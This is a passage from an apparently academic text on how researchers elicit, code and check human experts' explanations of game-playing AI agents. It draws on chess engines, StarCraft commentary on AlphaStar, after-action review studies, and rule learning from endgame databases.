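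Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson that the reasons for an action are often unavailable to the person who acted, and they cite Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people identified the causes of their own behaviour no more accurately than observers did. The two papers differ on how much else people can report. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) challenged the finding itself, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted could account for the data. It also argued that the comparison with observers was confounded. One difficulty is that a participant might remember the real cause while an observer gives the same answer by guessing well.

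Ericsson and Simon's position seems to apply better than Nisbett and Wilson's to chess players describing their own games. Players often consider candidate moves one at a time and can name them as they do so, unlike people who change their minds about electric shocks without noticing. But "I looked at the knight move, then the bishop move" is safer to trust than "I chose the bishop because I prefer open positions", the kind of causal claim Nisbett and Wilson distrusted.

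### What skilled players leave out

As players become more skilled, they can report less of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that when people repeat a mental process many times, it tends to become automatic, and they can no longer report its intermediate steps. They were describing people doing many trials in a laboratory, but a chess master has had decades of practice. A master rejects most legal moves without considering them, so a protocol of the master's thoughts will contain no reasons for rejecting them. Nisbett and Wilson borrow a simple example of the same thing in memory. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, you know it at once, but if they ask how you came up with it, you can say only that it came to you.

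Players also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Suppose a player says that an engine exchanges queens whenever its king is under attack. Another strong player will understand that this does not apply if the exchange loses a rook. A beginner might not, and a researcher who writes the statement down as a rule will miss the exception.

Asking the player to explain the agent to a beginner brings out some of these conditions. According to Ericsson and Simon, the descriptions people make for themselves are compact and full of private references, and people have to do further work to make them understandable to others. The explanation for a beginner is therefore more complete, but further from what the player was thinking. Shapiro observed that experts are good at supplying examples, which suggests another approach. A researcher can show the player two positions that differ by one pawn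 and ask whether the agent would treat them differently. If the player says yes, the difference often points to a condition they would not have thought to state.

### Explaining somebody else's move

Nisbett and Wilson, and Ericsson and Simon, wrote about people reporting on themselves, whereas a player who explains an agent is reporting on something else. Thinking aloud may give an excellent record of how the player arrived at "it wants to trade bishops", but that statement could still be wrong about the agent.

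The dispute matters less here because a player who explains an agent is always an observer, matching an action to a plausible cause. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people are often in the same position when they explain their own behaviour.

They argue that such guesses are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If a program captures a knight because the capture raises its score, almost any player will guess the reason. But when Thompson's program separated its king and rook, the natural explanation was that it had blundered. This is discouraging for explaining agents, because players' explanations are likely to be most accurate for moves that need no explanation and least accurate for the strange moves people ask about.

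Players do have an advantage over the observers in those experiments, because they can watch the same agent make thousands of decisions, set up new positions, and find out that they were wrong. Their accuracy comes from this experience, so a good interview should ask about it. "What have you seen it do that makes you think so?" is a more useful question than "why?" alone, because the answer contains evidence that others can check.

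### After-action review for AI

The US Army devised the *after-action review* in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader restates the objectives and asks what was supposed to happen and what did happen, and the group then discusses why and how to do better. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, turned this into a fixed sequence for one person assessing an AI agent, with a researcher asking the questions. It has seven steps:

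1. The researcher explains the game and how the review will work.
2. The researcher explains the agent's objective.
3. The participant says what they think should happen in the next three rounds.
4. The participant watches those rounds and says what happened.
5. The participant says why, and notes anything good, bad or interesting on an index card. The researcher then shows them part of the agent's search, and they explain its decision again.
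6. The participant says what they would change, and whether they would let the agent make this decision, and others of its kind, on their behalf.
7. After the last decision, the participant answers a questionnaire about the whole session.

The participant repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review. The index cards follow the structure shoutcasters used in their analysis of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent.

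The Army's list of steps, which Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) reprint in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, includes the commander's intent, and an army can ask its commander. When the agent is a program, nobody in the room knows what the intent was, so the adaptation replaces the question about what was supposed to happen with one about what the participant expects.

Mai and colleagues tried the sequence on 11 university students who knew real-time strategy games and had never taken an AI course. The students watched a replay of a simplified StarCraft contest. In each round, two agents secretly chose which troops to produce and in which of two lanes, and the troops then marched and fought on their own. The agent under review chose by searching two rounds ahead. The students saw part of this search as a tree showing the four actions the agent rated highest, the enemy's best replies,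 the situations the agent predicted, and its estimates of how good each one was. They assessed eight of the replay's 22 decisions in about 50 minutes.

The researchers sorted the students' answers by the kind of information they contained and found that different questions brought out different kinds. When asked what should happen next, the students talked mainly about what could happen. When asked what had happened, they talked about the state of the game and what the agent had done. When asked for improvements, they described how to do something better. Many students said that the sequence of questions kept their thinking organised, and some complained that it was repetitive. One said it had not helped because they already understood the agent from their experience with such games.

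Of the 750 pieces of information that the researchers counted, only five concerned why the agent had *not* done something. The sequence has no direct question about this, and people seldom volunteered it.

The study also recorded students overinterpreting the agent. Several seemed certain that it had a long-term plan. One was sure that it was trying to destroy the enemy base in the bottom lane, and another believed it had followed a plan throughout the game. The tree could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead. But if its evaluation kept favouring the bottom lane, it would keep building there, and its play could look planned. The students may well have described a real pattern in its play, but they were wrong to treat that pattern as the agent's intention.

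This study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the sequence made anyone better at judging the agent. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours. A coin flip put 33 in the review group and 32 in the comparison group. Both groups watched the same agent in a game of the same kind, predicted its next action, and saw the same display of its search. They had to find problems in its reasoning at two decisions, which together contained ten known faults. In one fault, the agent predicted that two units of a certain type would appear next round, although the only building that produced them could make just one per round. The faults arose naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some that people could hardly see.

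| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 18% | 12% |

The review group did better on each of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues describe its members as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The shares in the table differ by a factor of about three. That is still a large effect, although people using the review missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of the problems they reported were not among the ten.

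The part of the review that helped is harder to identify. The other group only had to say what the agent had just done, while the review group also had to explain why it had done so and what they would change. The review group had to finish each row of the display before starting the next, and could label the problems they found. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions. Any of these differences could have produced much of the improvement. A fairer test of the questions would give the other group equally long prompts on another subject and make both groups work through the display in the same order.

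Both studies also depended on an agent that could display its predictions. People found faults by noticing that the displayed numbers were impossible or contradicted each other. A player watching a black-box agent has nothing comparable to inspect. The results suggest that structured questions make people examine what they see more closely, which is a good reason to ask expert players such questions too. But neither study tested whether participants' explanations of the agent's actions were true.

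### A set of questions for one position

The following questions adapt the same sequence for a player who knows the agent well. They add the contrast that the students rarely volunteered and call for testable predictions.

1. Before seeing the move: "What do you expect it to play, and what else would not surprise you?"
2. "What did it do?"
3. "Why do you think it did that, and what have you seen it do before that makes you think so?"
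4. "Why didn't it play this other move?" The researcher names the move that most strong players would choose.
5. "What is the smallest change to the position that would make it choose differently?"
6. "How sure are you? If we tried ten changes of that kind, how many times would it do what you say?"

Suppose the agent is Thompson's database, defending with a rook against White's queen, and it has just moved the rook far away from its king. The player expected the rook to stay close. They describe the move and suggest that the program made it because the queen has no check that also attacks the rook, so the rook is safe at a distance. They have seen the program do this in several earlier games. They think keeping the rook beside the king would let White drive the two apart and win sooner. If the queen did have such a double attack, they would expect the program to keep the rook and king together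 in eight cases out of ten.

The first answer shows that the player would not have predicted the move, so their later explanation deserves more caution. In the fourth answer, the player makes a claim about depth that the researcher can check against the table. To check the fifth answer, the researcher can move the queen to a square where the double attack exists and see what the program does. Changing the position and watching what happens also works with an engine.

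The second question separates description from interpretation. A player who says "It abandoned its king" instead of "It moved the rook to the far side of the board" has added a theory to the description, perhaps without noticing. When researchers ask only why, they get the two mixed together.

In the final question, the researcher asks for a number of cases because "fairly sure" is too vague. Giving a number also lets an honest player say they are guessing. The researcher should accept "I don't know" as an answer to any of the six questions, and say so at the start. Otherwise the player may treat the interview as a test and give a reason for everything.

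### How the question and the result change the answer

Small changes in a question's wording can suggest a theory to the player. "What was its plan?" implies that the agent had one. "Why did it sacrifice the pawn?" implies that the agent treated the loss as a sacrifice, when its evaluation may not have registered a loss. It's safer to use the plain name of the move until the player chooses a stronger word.

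The first question in the loop used by Mai and colleagues, "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?", is ambiguous because "should" can mean either what the agent will probably do or what it ought to do. If the agent does something other than what the participant said, the researcher can't tell whether the participant misjudged the agent or disagreed with it. Asking "What do you expect it to do?" removes the ambiguity. Mai and colleagues list question wording among the things that could have influenced their results, particularly in the informally worded spoken interview at the end.

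Khanna and colleagues told all participants beforehand that the agent would lose and asked them to look for problems. Both groups heard the same thing, so the comparison between them is fair. But knowing that an agent lost gives people a reason to see mistakes in its earlier decisions, and participants might have raised fewer false alarms if they had not known.

Players probably have the opposite bias when explaining a famous chess engine's moves. A player who knows that a strange pawn move led to a brilliant win will look for a deep idea behind it, and may find one even if the move was irrelevant to the win. The player may also sincerely remember understanding the move at the time, just as the essay writers remembered always holding their new opinions. Researchers can reduce this bias by stopping the replay before the result is clear and writing down the player's answer before continuing.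 They should choose positions from losses and draws as well as wins, without telling players which is which. Hiding the results is hard with well-known games, since a player who has studied AlphaZero's published games will recognise many of them.

Knowing that the agent is a machine can also bias players' answers. Players have stereotypes about computers, such as that they are greedy for material, never tire of defending, or play odd moves because of very deep calculation. The last stereotype leads players to treat the agent's mistakes as evidence of depth. Interviewers can check for this bias by mixing the agent's moves with moves by strong humans, removing the names, and asking about all of them in the same way. If players explain a move as "long-range calculation" when they believe a machine made it and as "a slip" when they believe a person did, their explanation is based on who they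 think played the move.

However, removing the names prevents the player from using their knowledge of this particular agent, which is the reason for asking them. They may also attribute moves to human motives, such as nerves or time pressure, that the agent doesn't have. A researcher could ask first without the name and then again with it, and keep both answers.

### Free descriptions of unfamiliar games

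Fixed questions can also miss things, because the researcher must decide in advance what to ask. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) used an almost completely open question in *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 small text games they built, whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Each time the player presses a key, a short string of characters on the screen changes. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. After finishing each game, people had to describe in their own words how they thought it worked.

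These players were explaining a game's rules rather than an agent's choices. They were recruited from universities and puzzle communities and had never seen the games before. But their task resembles that of a player facing a black-box agent, because they could act, watch what happened, and revise their ideas. At least one person beat each game on their first attempt, sometimes after more than an hour. Many of the games include a mode where players can experiment safely, much as a chess player can set up test positions for an engine.

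Winning a game, as Roycroft did, does not prove that the player can describe how it works. Battleday and colleagues used the human games only to confirm that people could win, and did not use the descriptions to study how people understand such games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model from Google, won 18 of the 70 games without help and 69 when the researchers gave it a short, correct statement of each game's rules. The same test could roughly measure how much of the rules a player had put into words if the model were given the player's own description instead. The model might make up for a poor description by experimenting, so its results without help would have to serve as the baseline.

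The project also required the AI systems it tested with extra software tools to finish with a more specific report, covering the mechanics they had discovered, the objective, useful strategies and "remaining uncertainties". Researchers should ask human experts about their remaining uncertainties too. In an open description, players tend to say what they believe and leave out what they tried and failed to explain. When they are explaining an agent, those failures may be the best guide to which positions to study next.

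## Analysing what players say

A player who talks through a game for an hour can easily produce 9,000 words. A researcher who picks out the best lines from the transcript will tend to choose ones that fit what they already think about the agent. *Coding* makes this harder. The researcher defines a set of categories, puts every statement into one or more of them, and counts the statements in each. One group at Oregon State University has done this in several studies of strategy games, analysing how people explain StarCraft matches.

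### From talk to codes

Suppose a player watching a chess engine says, "Hang on, my phone. Right, it has pushed the pawn on the edge. It'll probably open a line for the rook, and I like that. With the king stuck there, you attack on that side. It pushed because the king can't get away."

The researcher first splits this into statements, and where the splits fall can change the result. Splitting the last sentence at "because", for example, would turn a reason into two descriptions, one of a pawn and one of a king. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* that they may have lost some reasons this way, because their commentators often talked over one another and it was hard to tell where a statement ended.

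The researcher then removes anything unrelated to the game, which in this example is only the mention of the phone. Professional commentary needs more filtering because commentators tell jokes to fill quiet moments.

The next step is to choose categories, or codes. A researcher can build them from the data, by grouping similar statements and naming the groups, or borrow them from earlier work so that the results are comparable. The Oregon State group did both. It took its main set from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had classified the questions people ask about AI systems. These codes are *what* (anything about what happened or the state of the game), *what could happen*, *how to* (rules and general advice), *why did* and *why didn't*. The group added *judgement*, for remarks on how good an action was. A statement can have more than one code.

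### How far two coders agree

Two people now code the same sample without consulting each other. If they often disagree, the counts depend on who did the coding. For the invented example, their work might look like this:

| Statement | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| It has pushed the pawn on the edge. | what | what |
| It'll probably open a line for the rook, and I like that. | what could happen; judgement | what could happen |
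| With the king stuck there, you attack on that side. | how to | why did |
| It pushed because the king can't get away. | why did | why did |

The StarCraft studies measure inter-rater agreement with the *Jaccard index*. If A is the set of labels the first coder assigned, each tied to its statement, and B is the second coder's set, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The top line counts the labels that both coders gave to the same statement, and the bottom line counts the labels that at least one of them gave. Here the coders share three labels out of six, so J is 50 per cent.

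That is too low, so the two coders would now discuss why. The second coder probably just overlooked "I like that". The third statement is harder to code because it states a general rule and also hints at the engine's reason. They might decide to count a rule as a reason only when the player applies it to the move in question, write that down, and try again on new statements. In the StarCraft studies, the coders usually stopped at around 80 per cent agreement and then divided up the remaining material or left it to one person, so most of the final codes come from one person's reading.

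The Jaccard index can be high by chance when a code is very common. If two coders each marked a random 90 per cent of statements as relevant, the sets they marked would still overlap by about 82 per cent. Unlike measures such as Cohen's kappa, the Jaccard index does not subtract the agreement expected by chance, so a reader needs to know how common each code was to interpret a high figure.

### What commentators explain

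In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) applied this procedure to shoutcasters. They randomly selected one game from each of ten professional StarCraft II matches from 2016 and 2017. Each game had two commentators, and there were 16 in total because some appeared more than once.

Two researchers independently coded 32 per cent of the statements as relevant or irrelevant, with 95 per cent agreement. The relevant material came to 1,024 explanations. Nobody had asked the commentators any questions, so the coders had to decide which question from a viewer each explanation would have answered. They reached 80 per cent agreement on 34 per cent of the explanations before splitting up the rest.

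In 595 of the explanations, the commentators described what was happening, and in 376 they described what could happen. They gave rules or advice in 233 and judged an action in 112. They explained why a player had done something in only 27, and why a player had not done something in six. These proportions were very similar across the ten pairs of commentators.

The researchers were surprised that commentators gave so few reasons, since about 19 per cent of the people in an earlier study by Lim and Dey had wanted to know why a system did something. Dodge and colleagues suggest that commentators may not have time. To explain why a player is building air defences, a commentator has to connect something a scout saw a minute ago with an attack that may come later, all while the game continues. Commentators in the recordings often interrupt themselves to keep up. Another possibility is that a knowledgeable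 audience needs few reasons because it already understands what professionals do. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, because they contain nothing from the audience.

The researchers' definitions of the codes probably lowered the number too. One commentator praised a player's manoeuvre and added that "he knows he can't fight Neeb front on right now". Dodge and colleagues present this as a judgement, but it also gives the player's reason. Another commentator said that with four enemy units across the map a player needs more cheap soldiers, which means fewer workers. They present this as a how-to remark, and note that it also explains why the player isn't making more workers. The third chess statement poses the same difficulty. Viewers could have worked out a reason from many more than 33 of the explanations.

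The agreement rate barely reflects how well the coders agreed on these rare codes. A 34 per cent sample would contain about 350 explanations with about 460 labels, perhaps 11 of them reasons. If the two coders had disagreed about all 11 and agreed about everything else, the Jaccard index would still have been about 95 per cent. A researcher who cares mainly about reasons should therefore report agreement for that code separately, and have both coders code every statement that either thinks might contain a reason.

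### What commentators look at and how they describe it

An explainer can use only the information they have found, so Dodge and colleagues also studied how the commentators moved between the game's information displays. They report 110 such moves in their text, although the figures in their table add up to 112. Two people coded the circumstances of 21 per cent of these moves, again with 80 per cent agreement.

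The commentators opened the list of each side's current units 51 times, 30 of them when a fight was about to start. In 36 cases, they switched the screen to show only what one player could see. They looked at measures of performance, such as income or losses, 18 times in ten games, often just after a fight had ended.

These numbers leave out the display the commentators relied on most, which shows what each side is currently building. They kept it on the screen permanently, so there were no visits to count. The small overview map is also left out, because they used it too often to count. The totals also hide large differences between pairs of commentators. Three of the ten pairs made 43 of the 51 visits to the list of units.

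StarCraft hides the parts of the map that a player's own troops can't see, but commentators normally see everything. A commentator who explains an attack by pointing to an undefended base may therefore be giving a reason the player could not have had. In 29 of the 36 cases where commentators switched to one player's view, they did so to check what the player had learned by scouting. Anyone explaining a StarCraft agent would need to make the same check.

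The group coded the content of the explanations using categories adapted from a 2010 study by Ronald Metoyer and colleagues. In that study, as Dodge and colleagues describe it, a novice watched an expert play the strategy game Wargus and asked questions, while the expert thought aloud and answered. Those experts were explaining their own play, whereas shoutcasters explain someone else's and have to guess what their viewers want to know. Even so, the same three kinds of object came up most in both studies: things that fight, things that produce, and the enemy.

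Agreement on these content codes averaged 78 per cent. The counts show how commentators suggest a strategy without stating it. When a commentator says that a player has taken a "really quick third" base, a viewer who knows the game understands that the player is putting money into growth and has less to spend on soldiers. Commentators gave exact numbers for workers 46 times and vague ones only 12 times, but often said only that a player had "a lot of" some cheap soldier. The game displays the number of workers prominently, and losing five of them matters, while one more cheap soldier makes little difference.

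All of these players were human. A commentator watching a professional can draw on years of playing the same game with the same human abilities and limits, so "He's worried about an attack from the air" is a reasonable guess about another person. Said of an agent, it is a claim about a mechanism that the commentator has no experience of. The proportions may not carry over to agents either. Lim and Dey found that people asked "why" more often when a system did something unexpected, and a strong agent is likely to surprise its audience more than a professional following a familiar plan. Dodge and colleagues sensibly propose the commentators as a model for software that explains agents, but their data come entirely from people explaining how other people play.

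### Players who thought they were watching an agent

The same group then studied the people who want explanations. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2018) recruited 20 undergraduates who had played StarCraft for at least ten hours and were not studying computer science. The students worked in pairs so that they would talk naturally. Each pair tried to make sense of an AI agent's decisions while watching a 16-minute replay, which they could pause and rewind.

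The replay showed two human professionals, ByuL and Stats, with their names changed to "CPU1" and "Human". The researchers told the students that the AI was unfinished and had some flaws. They used deception because they could not find an agent that played well enough. The students generally believed it, and one speculated about how somebody had programmed CPU1.

The students asked each other 202 questions. Of these, 148 were "what" questions, such as whether a player had just lost a scout. Only 14 were about why a player had done something, and seven were about why a player had not done something.

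Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so they could have skewed the total. They were also the slowest, taking 55 and 61 minutes over the replay while some others took about 20. Excluding these two pairs makes little difference to the proportions. Of the remaining 62 questions, 45 (73 per cent) are "what" questions and five (8 per cent) are "why" questions. But half of the pairs asked no "why" questions, so the study provides little evidence about what kinds of reason people look for.

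There are other reasons for caution. The researchers did not measure agreement again for these questions. They relied on the 80 per cent agreement that the same people had reached on the commentators' explanations, although a student's half-finished question may be harder to classify than a professional's sentence. They also counted only questions, which excluded one student's remark that it was interesting that the "AI" still hadn't started collecting gas at some of its bases. That remark is effectively a "why didn't" question. Students also had little reason to ask a partner why an agent did something when the partner knew no more about it than they did.

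### What the students missed

The researchers also asked the students to write down every decision that was critically important to the result. The ten pairs listed 228 decisions, 85 per cent of which concerned fighting or building. Eight pairs included decisions to open a new base, which brings in more resources.

The replay file records eight new bases, and only one pair of students noted all of them. The researchers traced nine of the omissions to distractions. In eight of these cases, the students were watching troops that were fighting or looked as if they might. One pair missed a base late in the game because they were following soldiers who turned out to be doing nothing. Students overlooked new bases even a minute and a half into the game, when there were only 13 objects to watch.

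The same thing happened with scouting. The students listed scouting decisions until the fighting began, about five minutes in, and then listed almost none, although the scouting continued. Professional commentators on the same game made 18 remarks about scouting, most of them after that point. But experienced commentators can miss things too. In one game that Dodge and colleagues studied, the commentators were watching a fight at one player's base and missed the destruction of a base belonging to the other.

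Omissions from a transcript are hard to interpret. If players never mention an agent's scouting, it may be unimportant, they may take it for granted, or they may have been watching a battle elsewhere. A researcher can find out which by checking the game's record and replaying the moments the players didn't mention.

### Comparing explanations with questions

The 2021 paper by Penney and colleagues presents the two sets of results side by side. The percentages for commentators are shares of the 1,349 codes that the researchers assigned to the 1,024 explanations.

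| Code | Students' questions | Commentators' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What | 73% | 44% |
| What could happen | 8% | 28% |
| Why did | 7% | 2% |
| How to | 4% | 17% |
| Judgement | 4% | 8% |
| Why didn't | 3% | under 1% |

Penney and colleagues stress that both groups were mostly concerned with "what" and showed little interest in "why". They conclude that software explaining an agent in this kind of game should prioritize describing the state of play, what could happen next, and how to play.

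In the table, about 10 per cent of the students' questions asked for a reason, four times the share of the commentators' codes that supplied one (about 2.5 per cent). The students' partners also couldn't answer their questions, so counting those questions is a poor way to find out what people would like to know, and an even worse way to find out what they would need to judge an agent.

How well the students' questions match the commentators' remarks depends on how both are categorised. In 2018, the group reported that about 10 per cent of the students' "what" questions concerned earlier events, such as when a player had started a building. So did about 10 per cent of the "what" remarks by commentators in two games, which the researchers saw as a good match between demand and supply. The 2021 paper used a revised set of codes for the same students' questions and compared them with more commentary.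 In its table, 17 per cent of the questions fall in this category, against 3 per cent of the commentators' remarks.

Both groups consulted much the same displays, except that only three of the ten pairs of students kept the list of current building work on the screen, as every commentator did. Penney and colleagues think the other pairs didn't know how useful it was. When the students and the professionals watched the same game, they sometimes noticed the same things, such as that the supposed AI had fallen behind in upgrading its troops. The professionals seem to have differed mainly in knowing where to look when there was no fighting.

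### Experts on a real agent

By the time of the 2021 paper, DeepMind had released AlphaStar, which beat the professionals TLO and MaNa five games to nil each. Penney and colleagues studied recordings of two commentators from the earlier study describing these games live. They also used later analyses by MaNa and one of the commentators, Artosis, who could pause and rewind. This is the group's only work in the paper in which experts explain a real agent. The researchers could not interview anyone, and they reported the experts' comments on AlphaStar's odd behaviour without counting them by type.

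AlphaStar often had more than 20 workers, called probes, on a base's minerals. Players had long agreed that about 16 was right, and the game displays 16 as the target. The commentators first explained why the extra workers were wasteful, but they grew less sure as AlphaStar kept winning. By the last game, Artosis was wondering whether "maybe all of us have been undermaking probes".

Artosis wrote the question down before starting his own analysis and kept checking both sides' incomes. AlphaStar's was regularly higher. He suggested that the extra workers might help by replacing workers lost in a raid or by moving to a new base as soon as it was ready. The income figures are good evidence that the extra workers brought in more resources, but they don't show why AlphaStar made them. Artosis was wary of inventing reasons. "You don't want to just rationalize everything," he said about some troop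 movements he couldn't explain.

Simply counting positive and negative judgements would have misrepresented this material. In one game, AlphaStar put up a small building inside MaNa's base. Artosis first called it about as worthless as possible, then roughly eight minutes later called it a worthwhile sacrifice. A coder would record one negative judgement and one positive one, which would look like indecision, although the second came from further study. It would help to record when the player made each statement and what they had seen by then. MaNa recalled that he suspected a master plan in the same game because he was already losing four-nil.

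MaNa also complained that he could find no consistent tendencies in AlphaStar's play. It usually left the entrance to its base open, which human players consider dangerous, but in one game it built a wall there. Penney and colleagues point out that "AlphaStar" was a team of agents with five different network configurations. If so, players who looked for one policy behind all the games may have been looking for something that didn't exist. A researcher who filed all their remarks under one name would repeat the mistake, so the code sheet needs a column for the version of the agent.

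### Rating agents by playing them

In 2016, Man-Je Kim and colleagues invited 20 experienced players to play against StarCraft bots, the much weaker agents that people entered in competitions before AlphaStar, and to assess the bots' skill. The players ranked the bots differently from how their win rates against each other ranked them. According to Dodge and colleagues, the players gave more weight to qualities such as decision-making. Combat influenced the players' overall scores for the bots the most, which fits with how readily fights distracted the students.

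The two rankings measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that the players were wrong. A bot can win competitions with a trick that works only on other bots, and a human opponent may see through it at once. In a later study, Kim's group had people play bots from five years of competitions, and the people won 88 per cent of the games. The players' opinion may be the better guide to how a bot will do against humans, but the qualities they admire may be irrelevant to explaining why it beats other bots.

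### Explanations from lay observers

Some studies use people with no special skill at the game. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues collected 240 written explanations from 30 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers watched agents that had learned to play StarCraft II by trial and error. A third saw only the play, and the others also read one of two kinds of automatic explanation. Each worker then completed eight rounds of watching new play, predicting the agent's next action and explaining its behaviour in their own words. The researchers discarded gibberish and answers of fewer than three words, and excluded six people.

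The workers mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game most often. The third most common code was "temporal", for references to what the agent would do later. Workers typically said that the agent wanted a barracks so that it could train soldiers and then attack. Madumal and colleagues call this an *opportunity chain*, in which one event makes a second possible and the second causes a third. They later built software that produces explanations of this form.

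These observers seem much more interested in causes and plans than the commentators or the students were, probably largely because of the tasks. Someone who has just predicted an agent's next action, and finds a box for an explanation on the same page, will naturally write about the future. Most of the workers had also read explanations they could imitate, although those who hadn't mentioned causes too. The workers could also take their time, while the commentators had to keep up with a battle.

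The codes are not comparable either, even when they have the same name. For Madumal and colleagues, "temporal" means a future action. In the group's study of commentators it covers words about speed, order and timing, and in the students' questions it means a past event, so the three percentages measure different things. Madumal and colleagues checked their coding by rereading the explanations to look for concepts they had missed. This can catch omissions, but it doesn't measure whether another person would have assigned the same codes.

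### Counts and truth

The deception in the students' study allows an unusual check on their explanations, because the researchers knew that CPU1 was ByuL, a human professional, and the students did not. One student noticed that CPU1 was very thorough about spreading creep, a ground covering that lets its troops move faster, and explained that "because he is an AI he does it well". That explanation would be false even if two coders agreed perfectly on how to classify it and all 20 students had given it.

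Inter-rater agreement measures whether raters interpret a player's comments the same way, not whether the player was right or whether other players share the opinion. Agreement among players is some evidence for a view if they reached it independently and from different games. It is much weaker evidence if they all learned the same maxims or share the same ideas about computers. For example, most StarCraft professionals would have said that more than about 16 workers was a waste.

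A rare statement may also be the important one. If 19 players say that an agent attacks when it has the larger army, and one says that it attacks when it has lost sight of the enemy's scout, the numbers are no reason to prefer the first explanation. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the agent has the larger army and can still see the scout, so a researcher should look for such positions and watch what the agent does.

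The researcher can check "what" statements against the game's log, as the Oregon State group did with new bases, and can score statements about what will happen against the rest of the game. The commentators made 376 remarks about what could happen. Some of these concerned moves a player might have made instead, but scoring the actual predictions would show how well the commentators understood the players. "Why" statements are harder to check because there is no log to compare them with, but the coder can note what observation would count against each one. In the chess example, the player said that the engine pushed its pawn because the king couldn't get away. The obvious test is to give the king an escape square and see whether the engine still pushes.

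## Turning players' statements into rules and automatic explanations

Suppose a player says that an engine pushed its pawn because the enemy king couldn't get away. To reuse that remark in a new position, a program has to determine whether the remark applies there. Somebody can define "can't get away" precisely enough for the program to compute it, and the remark then becomes part of a rule. Alternatively, a neural network can learn from thousands of positions and remarks which words tend to go with which situations, without anybody defining the terms.

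A rule is easier to check, because anyone can see when it applies and try out its advice. The network requires much less work from the players, who only have to talk.

### A master and a program write rules together

Možina, Guid and colleagues note in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* that experts struggle to put their knowledge into words. Machine learning can bring out some of what they leave unsaid, but people often can't understand or extend the result. *Argument-based machine learning* combines experts' knowledge with machine learning. An ordinary rule-learning program takes examples labeled with the right answers and looks for conditions that separate one answer from another. It may settle on any conditions that fit, including some that no chess player would think of. In the argument-based version, the expert attaches a reason to a particular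 example, and the program has to use that reason in the rule it learns for that example. The expert can therefore explain one case at a time without having to state a general theory.

Guid, Mozina and colleagues (2009), in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases*, applied the method to checkmating a lone king with king, bishop and knight. White can force mate within 33 moves, but only in a corner of the bishop's colour, and many good players have trouble doing it.

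The program showed a chess master a position and asked him what goal White should pursue there, and why. He answered that White should constrain the black king, because it was close to the edge of the board and White's pieces did not constrain it. The program had no feature for this idea, so his answer led to a new one, "king constrained". This feature needs a definition that works in any position, perhaps the number of squares the king can still reach. The program could then learn roughly this rule: if the black king is near the edge and White's pieces do not constrain it, constrain it.

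The program next looked for counterexamples, positions where the rule applies but following it turns out badly according to an endgame database. It showed these to the master, who could change his reason or keep it. In one counterexample, he accepted a move that achieved his goal but led to mate in 11, although the best move would have led to mate in 6.

Taking 11 moves over a win that needs 6 scores 55 per cent on the efficiency measure in Roycroft's experiment. But rejecting the move would have required a condition to exclude that position from the rule, then more conditions for other positions, until the rule was as hard to remember as the database. Guid and colleagues gave up optimal play because they wanted a strategy that people could understand. The slower play matters little in this ending, since White has fifty moves before Black can claim a draw and never needs more than 33.

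Chess teachers and four grandmasters evaluated the result favourably. Experienced teachers are good judges of whether instructions are clear enough to use in a lesson, but their approval doesn't measure how many students can give mate afterwards. The rules explain how a person can win the ending but don't explain how the database chooses its moves.

The master supplied the concept, and the program found cases that might refute it. Roycroft, working alone with a database, had to think of such cases himself. In *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames*, Guid, Možina and colleagues describe teaching software built around a set of rules that connect the basic theory of an ending with the solution of a particular position. A search program generates new exercises.

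### Learning from an expert or from a database

In his thesis, Shapiro compared learning rules from a complete database with learning them from a person who makes mistakes. He used a harder ending than king and pawn against king. White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's move. The task was to classify each of 209,718 positions as won for White or not.

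He used a method he called *structured induction*. An expert divides the question into smaller ones, such as whether Black can delay the promotion by threatening a double attack, and supplies examples for each. The program then learns a short series of yes-or-no tests for each one. In the unstructured version, the program receives all the features at once and builds one large decision tree.

The first structured version took four weeks and 101 examples, and it misclassified 1,918 positions, or just under one per cent. Danny Kopec, a US National Master, then helped to improve it, and after six more weeks and a total of 364 examples, it misclassified 15. Shapiro had no database for this ending until then, so nobody working on it could have known that only 15 errors remained. Once he had one, he corrected them in less than two hours.

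A selection of 61 examples was enough to produce the correct structured rule, while a correct unstructured tree took 175. Shapiro also estimated how much of the work the expert's division of the problem was doing. If a proportion p of the positions are wins, someone who knows only that proportion faces an average uncertainty per position of

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here p is about 0.62, so H is 0.959 bits. A perfect rule removes all of this uncertainty. When Shapiro trained unstructured trees on the same 61 examples, they removed only 0.151 bits on average. He credits the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84 per cent, to the structure. He acknowledges that the learning program may also have worked better because it had fewer features to handle at a time, so the expert's share could be smaller.

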